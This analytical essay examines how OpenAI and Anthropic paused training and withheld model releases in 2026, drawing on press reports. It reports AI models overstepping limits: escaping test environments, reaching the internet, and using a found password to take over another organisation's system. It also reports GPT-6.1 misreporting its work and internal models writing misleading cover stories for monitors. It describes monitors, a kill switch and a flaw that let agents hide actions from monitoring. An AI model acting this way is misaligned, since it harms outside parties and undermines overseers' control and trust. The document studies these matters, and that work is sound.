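The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. The company used the time to attack and strengthen its research systems and to extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold longer while it looked for evidence of good behaviour in smaller runs. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

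OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and developers within days. It kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI also trained the model to be more cautious with users flagged as potentially high-risk. These limits changed what most people could do with the model, but they followed from a test finding, and there is no public sign that an employee had to ask for them.

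The delay to Astra was probably short. Outsiders can't measure it exactly because OpenAI hadn't announced a launch date. But even if the company had planned to launch on 8 August, the day after it slowed the release, Astra would have been only 26 days late.

On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The model contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI says one of its monitors, a second model that watches the one in training, caught the incident, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of those models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

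During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and decided to train its frontier models without live internet access until it has adequate safeguards.

OpenAI itself decided when it had done enough. On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

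In August, OpenAI wrote that the pauses had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". By 1 December it was describing its halt to training and evaluation as a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI gave no figure in either statement. The pauses seem too disruptive to have been only for show, but they mainly changed how OpenAI trained and tested its models rather than which ones it released.

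### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, as soon as October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing long tasks without human help.

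But it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways, according to the Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It was more deceptive and didn't always tell users the truth about what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse on *scope authorisation*, or staying within what the user has allowed. It would push ahead without asking, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. For example, if a user asked such a model to find out why a website is slow, it might change the site's settings without permission and then report that it had only looked.

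OpenAI had advertised progress on these same qualities a few weeks earlier, when it called GPT-6 Astra "a significant step forward in model alignment" and said it was better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. If OpenAI had launched GPT-6.1 in October, it would have had to admit in its safety report that the new model was a step backwards.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. The persistence may itself contribute to that behaviour, because a model that keeps trying when blocked will finish more tasks but is also more likely to get round a deliberate restriction.

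OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model, the version from before reinforcement learning, for further training and for later GPT-6 models. It also plans to study what caused the faults. Some journalists wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the release and others that it had delayed it. There isn't much difference, because the public won't get this version but may well get another built on the same base.

None of these accounts identifies who made the decision. Jain explained it to the press. Altman told CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business and that the model wouldn't have been good for users. Under OpenAI's written rules, the decision was up to Altman or someone he had chosen, so he at least accepted it.

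Beaumont (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the concerns were "voiced by its researchers". The Journal wrote that researchers had raised them during internal testing. These phrases could describe a complaint or only a tester reporting bad results.

It would help to know whether OpenAI had set a limit in advance. Suppose it had decided to reject any model that exceeded its authority in more than 2% of tasks, and GPT-6.1 did so in 5%. (Both numbers are invented.) That result would have stopped the launch without anyone having to complain. If OpenAI had set no limit, somebody had to argue that the decline was too large.

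Jain's remark about balancing suggests that people had to weigh the results. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.1 Instant despite a lower score, so a lower score didn't automatically stop a launch. The researchers therefore probably had some room to persuade their managers. But no public message shows any of them asking OpenAI to hold GPT-6.1 back. On present evidence, the case is better classed as a routine test finding that researchers may have urged managers to act on than as a complaint that OpenAI heeded.

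The breach may not fully explain why the researchers who examined GPT-6.1 succeeded where the employees' earlier emails had failed, because the two groups also had different evidence. The employees were warning about what OpenAI might fail to notice, which is hard to prove with a test score, while the researchers could point to two results that had got worse. Each group might have got the same response whether it raised its concerns before or after the breach.

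Holding back GPT-6.1 was also easier than many of the things employees ask for. OpenAI had released a new flagship model less than a month earlier, and thezvi thought the company could skip a version. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is both dangerous and a bad product, and research on software engineers suggests that companies deal most readily with safety problems that also make the product worse. But thezvi also thought Opus 5.5 had given Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, a clear edge, which was a reason to launch.

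### Safety cases, wider monitoring and the Control Room

Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. This requirement is very close to what the two employees had wanted. Automated detectors check everything the model produces and pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

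That last rule shifts the burden of proof. The employees who wrote the emails had to convince executives that something might go wrong, but now, once the system raises its most serious alert, someone has to show that nothing has gone wrong. By November, OpenAI was monitoring frontier models in most settings, and it wrote that the breach had shown why it shouldn't rely on isolated test environments alone.

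OpenAI's safety-case guidelines, published in late September, cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also recommends that developers check whether a model can tell when it is being tested, and set a level of this awareness that would block the work, because such a model might behave well only during tests.

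The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve a run. thezvi would also like the board and technical staff to be able to block one, so that the power doesn't rest with a single level of management. The guidelines make room for dissents, so a tester's objection would become part of a dated document that the approvers have to read, whereas an email to an executive might go unread. The document would also be useful to outsiders if OpenAI let them see it.

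On 9 November OpenAI announced the Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that any research job in which a model works as an agent must now have an approved safety case. Each job gets an identity number, and whenever it requests output from a model, the software running the model checks that the job still has permission. After a researcher or a monitor orders a stop, the model can produce output for at most 35 more seconds. If the Control Room fails, it blocks every request.

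The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor gives the order to stop. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, an alert could take 30 minutes to arrive and the teams could take another 30 to examine it, so a model might keep working for about an hour before the order came. An automatic order from a monitor would come much faster. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results for the system or said how often it has stopped a job.

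Most of these controls can stop research without being able to stop a launch.

| Control | What it can stop | Is it a release gate? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved safety case | A research job | No, though a model can't launch if it can't finish training |
| Wider monitoring | A training run, a test or a staff session | No |
| Control Room | Model output for a research job | No, because OpenAI serves its public models through separate systems |
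| No live internet in training | A model's access to outside systems | No |
| Safeguards for critical capabilities | Development and launch of the most dangerous models | Yes, if the chief executive enforces the rule |
| Safety review between stages | The move from research to staff use, and from staff use to the public | Yes, if the reviewers can refuse |

The safety review between stages matters most for releases because it applies to models that aren't dangerous enough to count as critical. But OpenAI hasn't made clear who could stop a model from advancing, or whether an employee's open complaint would delay the result.

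In its November statement, OpenAI wrote that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". It cited GPT-6.1 as a model it had held back but didn't say how long it would delay other models. Outsiders would need the original launch plans to check the claim. They could learn more if OpenAI delayed a model because its safety case was too weak, after the model had passed its capability tests and been given a launch date.

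### David Robinson's resignation

OpenAI's stricter rules didn't satisfy David Robinson, who had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier models during his three and a half years at the company. He resigned in autumn 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and wasn't taking the care he thought necessary.

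Robinson objected to *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he wanted AI companies to draw more on safety expertise from other fields. He also thought that before anyone built significantly more capable systems, researchers needed new science to make sure such systems would behave well when nobody was watching.

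OpenAI replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had done both within the previous few months, so the reply has some substance. But Robinson complained that the company waits for problems before acting, and some of its biggest changes did follow incidents. It widened its monitoring after the July breach and cut off internet access after the September escape.

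GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 are better evidence for OpenAI, because the company restricted one and withheld the other before the public had them. In both cases a test had measured the danger, whereas before the July breach OpenAI had staff concerns but no comparable test result. Four decisions are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that OpenAI acts sooner on dangers it can measure than on dangers someone only points out. That would make Robinson's demand for new science more urgent, since managers would hear only somebody's opinion about a danger that nobody can measure yet.

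OpenAI and Robinson may disagree more about what to do next than about the facts. OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make a safety case as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, but it plans to keep training models while it works towards that standard. Robinson thinks the science should come before more training.

He published his essay as he left, so it is not itself an internal complaint. The published extracts show that someone who knew the release process well didn't trust it, even after the breach had led to new controls. They don't identify a launch that he tried to stop, so they can't show whether managers overruled him.

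### Would OpenAI have acted without the breach?

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down in August: the breach and the evidence that Astra might be critically dangerous. According to Axios, it stressed that its new measures were part of a wider tightening of standards as models improved, not simply a reaction to the breach. Any company would prefer to appear to have planned its safeguards, so the claim needs checking against what OpenAI did.

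The August monitoring rules make it possible to separate the breach's effect from that of OpenAI's earlier commitments, because they treat Astra and Sol differently. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had already promised to protect critical models during development, so it would have had to act on Astra even without the July breach. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might be critical, it extended monitoring to every use of that model with tools. But it also required monitoring for training and tests with models only as capable as Sol, which had not reached the critical level. The framework didn't require that step, so the breach is the better explanation for it.

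OpenAI would probably have limited GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions even without the breach. Its own rules called for strong safeguards on such a model, and Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview months earlier without a breach to prompt it.

The September pause probably wouldn't have happened without the breach. OpenAI had greatly expanded its monitoring after July, and one of its monitors caught the model that had reached the internet. DT Next reports that when the company later reviewed its older records, it found other cases of unauthorised internet access that it had missed at the time. Without the breach, it might have missed this case too. It might also have treated a message to a chatbot as a minor fault if its models hadn't already attacked another company.

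GPT-6.1 is the hardest case to judge. Its poor results would have given OpenAI a reason to withhold it even without the breach, and Altman described the decision as routine. But the breach had made it much more embarrassing to release a model that used outside services without permission. OpenAI had also just paused its most advanced training, and Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down. The pause didn't cover GPT-6.1, so it didn't force the decision, though it may have made the decision easier.

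Other pressures came too late to explain much of OpenAI's decision. The company announced it on the same day that Florida's attorney general publicised a request for a court to halt ChatGPT's development, and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. These events might have affected the timing of the announcement, but OpenAI had found the model's faults in earlier tests.

The two employees who wrote the emails eventually got something close to the monitoring they wanted. OpenAI gave up computing power for it and extended the rules in the following months. But after a breach on this scale, almost any company would have improved its monitoring, even if nobody had complained. The emails may still have helped engineers decide what to build after July. A planning document from that month that cited the emails would be good evidence of this, but none has become public.

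## Autumn 2026: Anthropic's delays and staff doubts about release

Other companies besides OpenAI were also talking about slowing down. By the start of September 2026, the leading AI companies had signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A company can support a slower pace for the industry and still launch its own next model on schedule. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to its first customers on 3 September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

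Ten days before the Opus launch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar appeal in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported his call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* At that point Anthropic had committed only to the proposal on evaluators, which didn't require it to hold back any release.

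Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same month over safety concerns. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that Coxon spoke at a protest outside the company's San Francisco headquarters when its shares began trading in November. More than 100 protesters called for a ban on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Coxon's resignation is a sign of serious doubt inside the company, but Nolan doesn't connect it with a particular launch, so outsiders have no release decision to examine.

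### The pauses after the summer's test incidents

Anthropic's first pauses of 2026 followed accidents. In late July, it reported two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The models were running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test.

Anthropic gave more detail in the papers it filed in October before selling shares to the public. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that four models got out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. A mistake in tests run with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. One model kept working on an impossible task until it found a stored password, which it used to take control of another organisation's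 system. It then changed settings and accessed someone's personal data. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight.

Anthropic suspended some cyber evaluations, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments and stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Axios reports that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. This requirement was stricter than a fixed end date, though Anthropic set the criteria itself.

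The incidents are enough to explain these steps without staff complaints. The steps also mainly affected training and testing. Suspending evaluations could even make a launch less safe, because the company would know less about the model, unless it also delayed the launch until the tests restarted. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 about three weeks after disclosing the pauses, so the pauses didn't stop releases for long.

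### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

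They worried mainly about controlling the models. Models trained by trial and reward get better at cheating for a higher score, which can include getting around safety restrictions. Researchers used to catch this by reading a model's written reasoning, but sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

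The companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. Another option was to give outsiders access only through products for particular fields, such as science or business. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might hold back even when this was costly. The summer's accidents support the quoted statement, since unreleased models caused them. A company also gives up less than it seems to by keeping a model internal if the model still helps its researchers build the next one.

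Two dozen sources are a lot for an anonymous story, and neither reply denied that the debate was happening. But some of the sources worked outside the two companies, and Mills doesn't say how many worked at each. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so even if every source worked there, they would be well under 1% of the staff. The sources' anonymity is understandable after OpenAI's dismissals in October, but it means nobody can check what they told their managers.

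The report also doesn't describe any complaint with a date, a recipient and a model. These details matter because a memo sent to the chief executive in August could have influenced a decision made in October, while grumbling to colleagues in November could not.

### What Anthropic is holding back

Six days after the Axios report, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which announced several delays. Press accounts conflated some of them. The six-week delay applies to *pretraining*, the initial stage of training, for a model that doesn't exist yet, but Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, begins by describing it as a delay to a model's public release. Johnson also quotes Amodei's passage on the postponed launches, which gives no end date.

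| What Anthropic is delaying | For how long | Reason given | Is it a release decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To protect the model from theft and improve its alignment | Only indirectly, by making a later launch likely |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers are below the standard that more capable models need | Yes |
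| Full internal use of one frontier model | No end date given | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring | No |
| Use of each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days after training | To slow recursive self-improvement | No |

The general release of new frontier models is therefore the only item in the essay that directly changes what the public gets. Amodei wrote that it meant "pushing back some model launches", so it affects more than one launch, but he didn't name the models in that passage. Scripps News notes that Anthropic had continued to update its Mythos and Fable models in recent months. The latest updates, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. Either the pause began after that date or Anthropic doesn't count these updates as new frontier models.

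METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. Some may be among the models Anthropic is holding back, but METR knew them only by codenames, so some could instead have gone on sale on 9 November under their public names. A pause in general release would still let Anthropic offer a model to selected customers, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview in April.

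According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said the training delay was not a response to a security incident or a credible concern about one. Anthropic is using the time to set up restricted computing systems where models would be harder to steal, and to review its training data. It has already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei may extend the delay in January if he isn't satisfied with the progress.

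The 14-day wait is an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company can use a significantly more powerful model to improve the next one. Safety research is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which projects qualify. Suppose a researcher uses a new model to find out why its predecessor makes mistakes in long tasks. She could call this alignment work, because some of those mistakes are unauthorised actions, but the answer would probably also make the next model more capable.

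### Why Anthropic delayed

Anthropic announced a costly delay six days after a report of staff dissent. The dates make it unlikely that the dissent caused the delay, at least in the case of training.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei calls for the industry to slow down |
| 26 October | Anthropic's share filing discloses a delay to pretraining of more than a month |
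| 5 November | METR reports that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before |
| 5 November | An Anthropic co-founder promises new safety steps "in the coming weeks" |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 24 November | Axios reports the staff doubts, and Anthropic's reply mentions a pretraining delay |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay announces the delays |

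The filing and the essay almost certainly describe the same delay, since both concern pretraining of a new frontier model. Anthropic had therefore made the decision at least four weeks before Axios published anything, so the Axios report can't have caused it. The doubts behind the report could still have caused it, because employees may have been raising them since the summer.

The delays also address only some of those doubts. Mills's sources feared models that deceive the people monitoring them. Better misuse classifiers would do little about that, since they mainly stop customers from using a model for harmful purposes, and protecting a model from theft wouldn't help either. Limiting one model's internal use while strengthening its monitoring fits the complaint much better, as does the extra time for alignment. NDTV reports that the filing gave protection against theft as the reason for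 the training delay, whereas the essay also mentioned alignment. Anthropic may have added that purpose later, perhaps partly because of its staff, or it may have told investors only about the part that mattered most to them.

Anthropic had other reasons to act. Its models had caused the summer's accidents. Amodei said no incident caused the training delay, but his statement doesn't cover the postponed launches. He attributed the postponements to classifiers that the company "found" were below standard, which sounds like the result of a routine test. Outside criticism was also growing. Days before the company's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

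Amodei had also been planning to ask for new laws. In the essay, he calls Anthropic's own measures "a demonstration of our belief in these principles", meaning the principles he wants Congress to adopt. He also describes a strategy called the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and its competitors copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic. On his account, job candidates can change what a company does without filing a complaint. Current staff could presumably do the same by threatening to leave.

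The essay doesn't attribute any of the delays to employees, but this isn't strong evidence that they had no influence. Executives usually prefer to describe decisions as their own, and a company that had just gone public had good reason not to publicize staff opposition.

The delay seems to have been real. Tech Trenches notes that no outsider saw the original November date, but accepts that there was some change to the schedule, because a false statement in a share filing carries legal risk. In the filing, Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress and hurt its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). A month later, the same delay was presented to the public in the essay as responsible leadership. Investor messaging could explain why Anthropic publicised the delay on 30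 November, but it explains the original decision to delay less well.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If METR is right, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in twelve. But even if it stopped improving its models for six weeks of the year, it would make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks as it used to make in 92. The delay sets Anthropic back in a close race but still leaves it moving much faster than it did a year ago.

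Anthropic lost six weeks to the delay, but its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the essay and closed at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the price had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before. The essay may not have caused the rise. The index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them, and there were unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

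The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from letting in evaluators. The November measures go further, because none of them depends on what competitors do. But they depend on Amodei's judgement, since he can end the training delay in January or lengthen it without any outside body's agreement.

### A warning that delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet

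Anthropic has a clearer case from before its 2026 delays. In February 2025, shortly before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was due to launch, members of the safety team warned Amodei that the model might help someone make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying a Bloomberg report, says he told the team to take the time it needed for rigorous tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

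The team's warning reached the person who could delay the launch, and he delayed it to investigate the danger they had described, a decision he called painful. He had strong reasons not to delay, because competitors were rushing out their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion.

The delay lasted only days and the tests cleared the model, so the warning changed the release date but apparently not the model. Looking for this kind of danger was also part of the safety team's job, and the company's Responsible Scaling Policy already covered biological weapons, so the warning was close to a routine test finding. Amodei's description of his own decision is also flattering. The case is still better evidence of a heeded warning than anything public about the autumn delays, because it includes who gave the warning, who received it and what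 he did next.

### What embedded evaluators can see

An outsider with enough access could find the same details for the 2026 decisions. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish their findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of how the models are built. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

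Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can examine the unpublished information and publish their conclusions.

METR's report of 5 November shows what difference this makes, although it came from a separate review that began before the embedded team arrived. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says METR spent 11 weeks examining computing and staffing data, surveys and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, according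 to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make it much harder to argue that the company's pace has hardly changed, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The public models alone could support that argument, apart from a jump with Mythos. The post also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. If she is right, employees worried about the pace of research can cite a written standard.

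The estimate is uncertain, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who promised new safety steps that day, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said publishing the details could help other developers go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

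The embedded team has better terms, but it is small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic has about 880 employees for each evaluator. In a critique of Amodei's second essay, thezvi complains that OpenAI and the other AI companies limit access, and blames their wish to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that tests and audits have enough force behind them. The evaluators assess and publish, so they can embarrass Anthropic over a launch, but they don't decide whether it goes ahead.

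An evaluator with access to the training plans could still settle some of the questions about November. She could find out when Anthropic first meant to start pretraining and when it changed the date, then ask the people who made that decision which staff objections they had already read.
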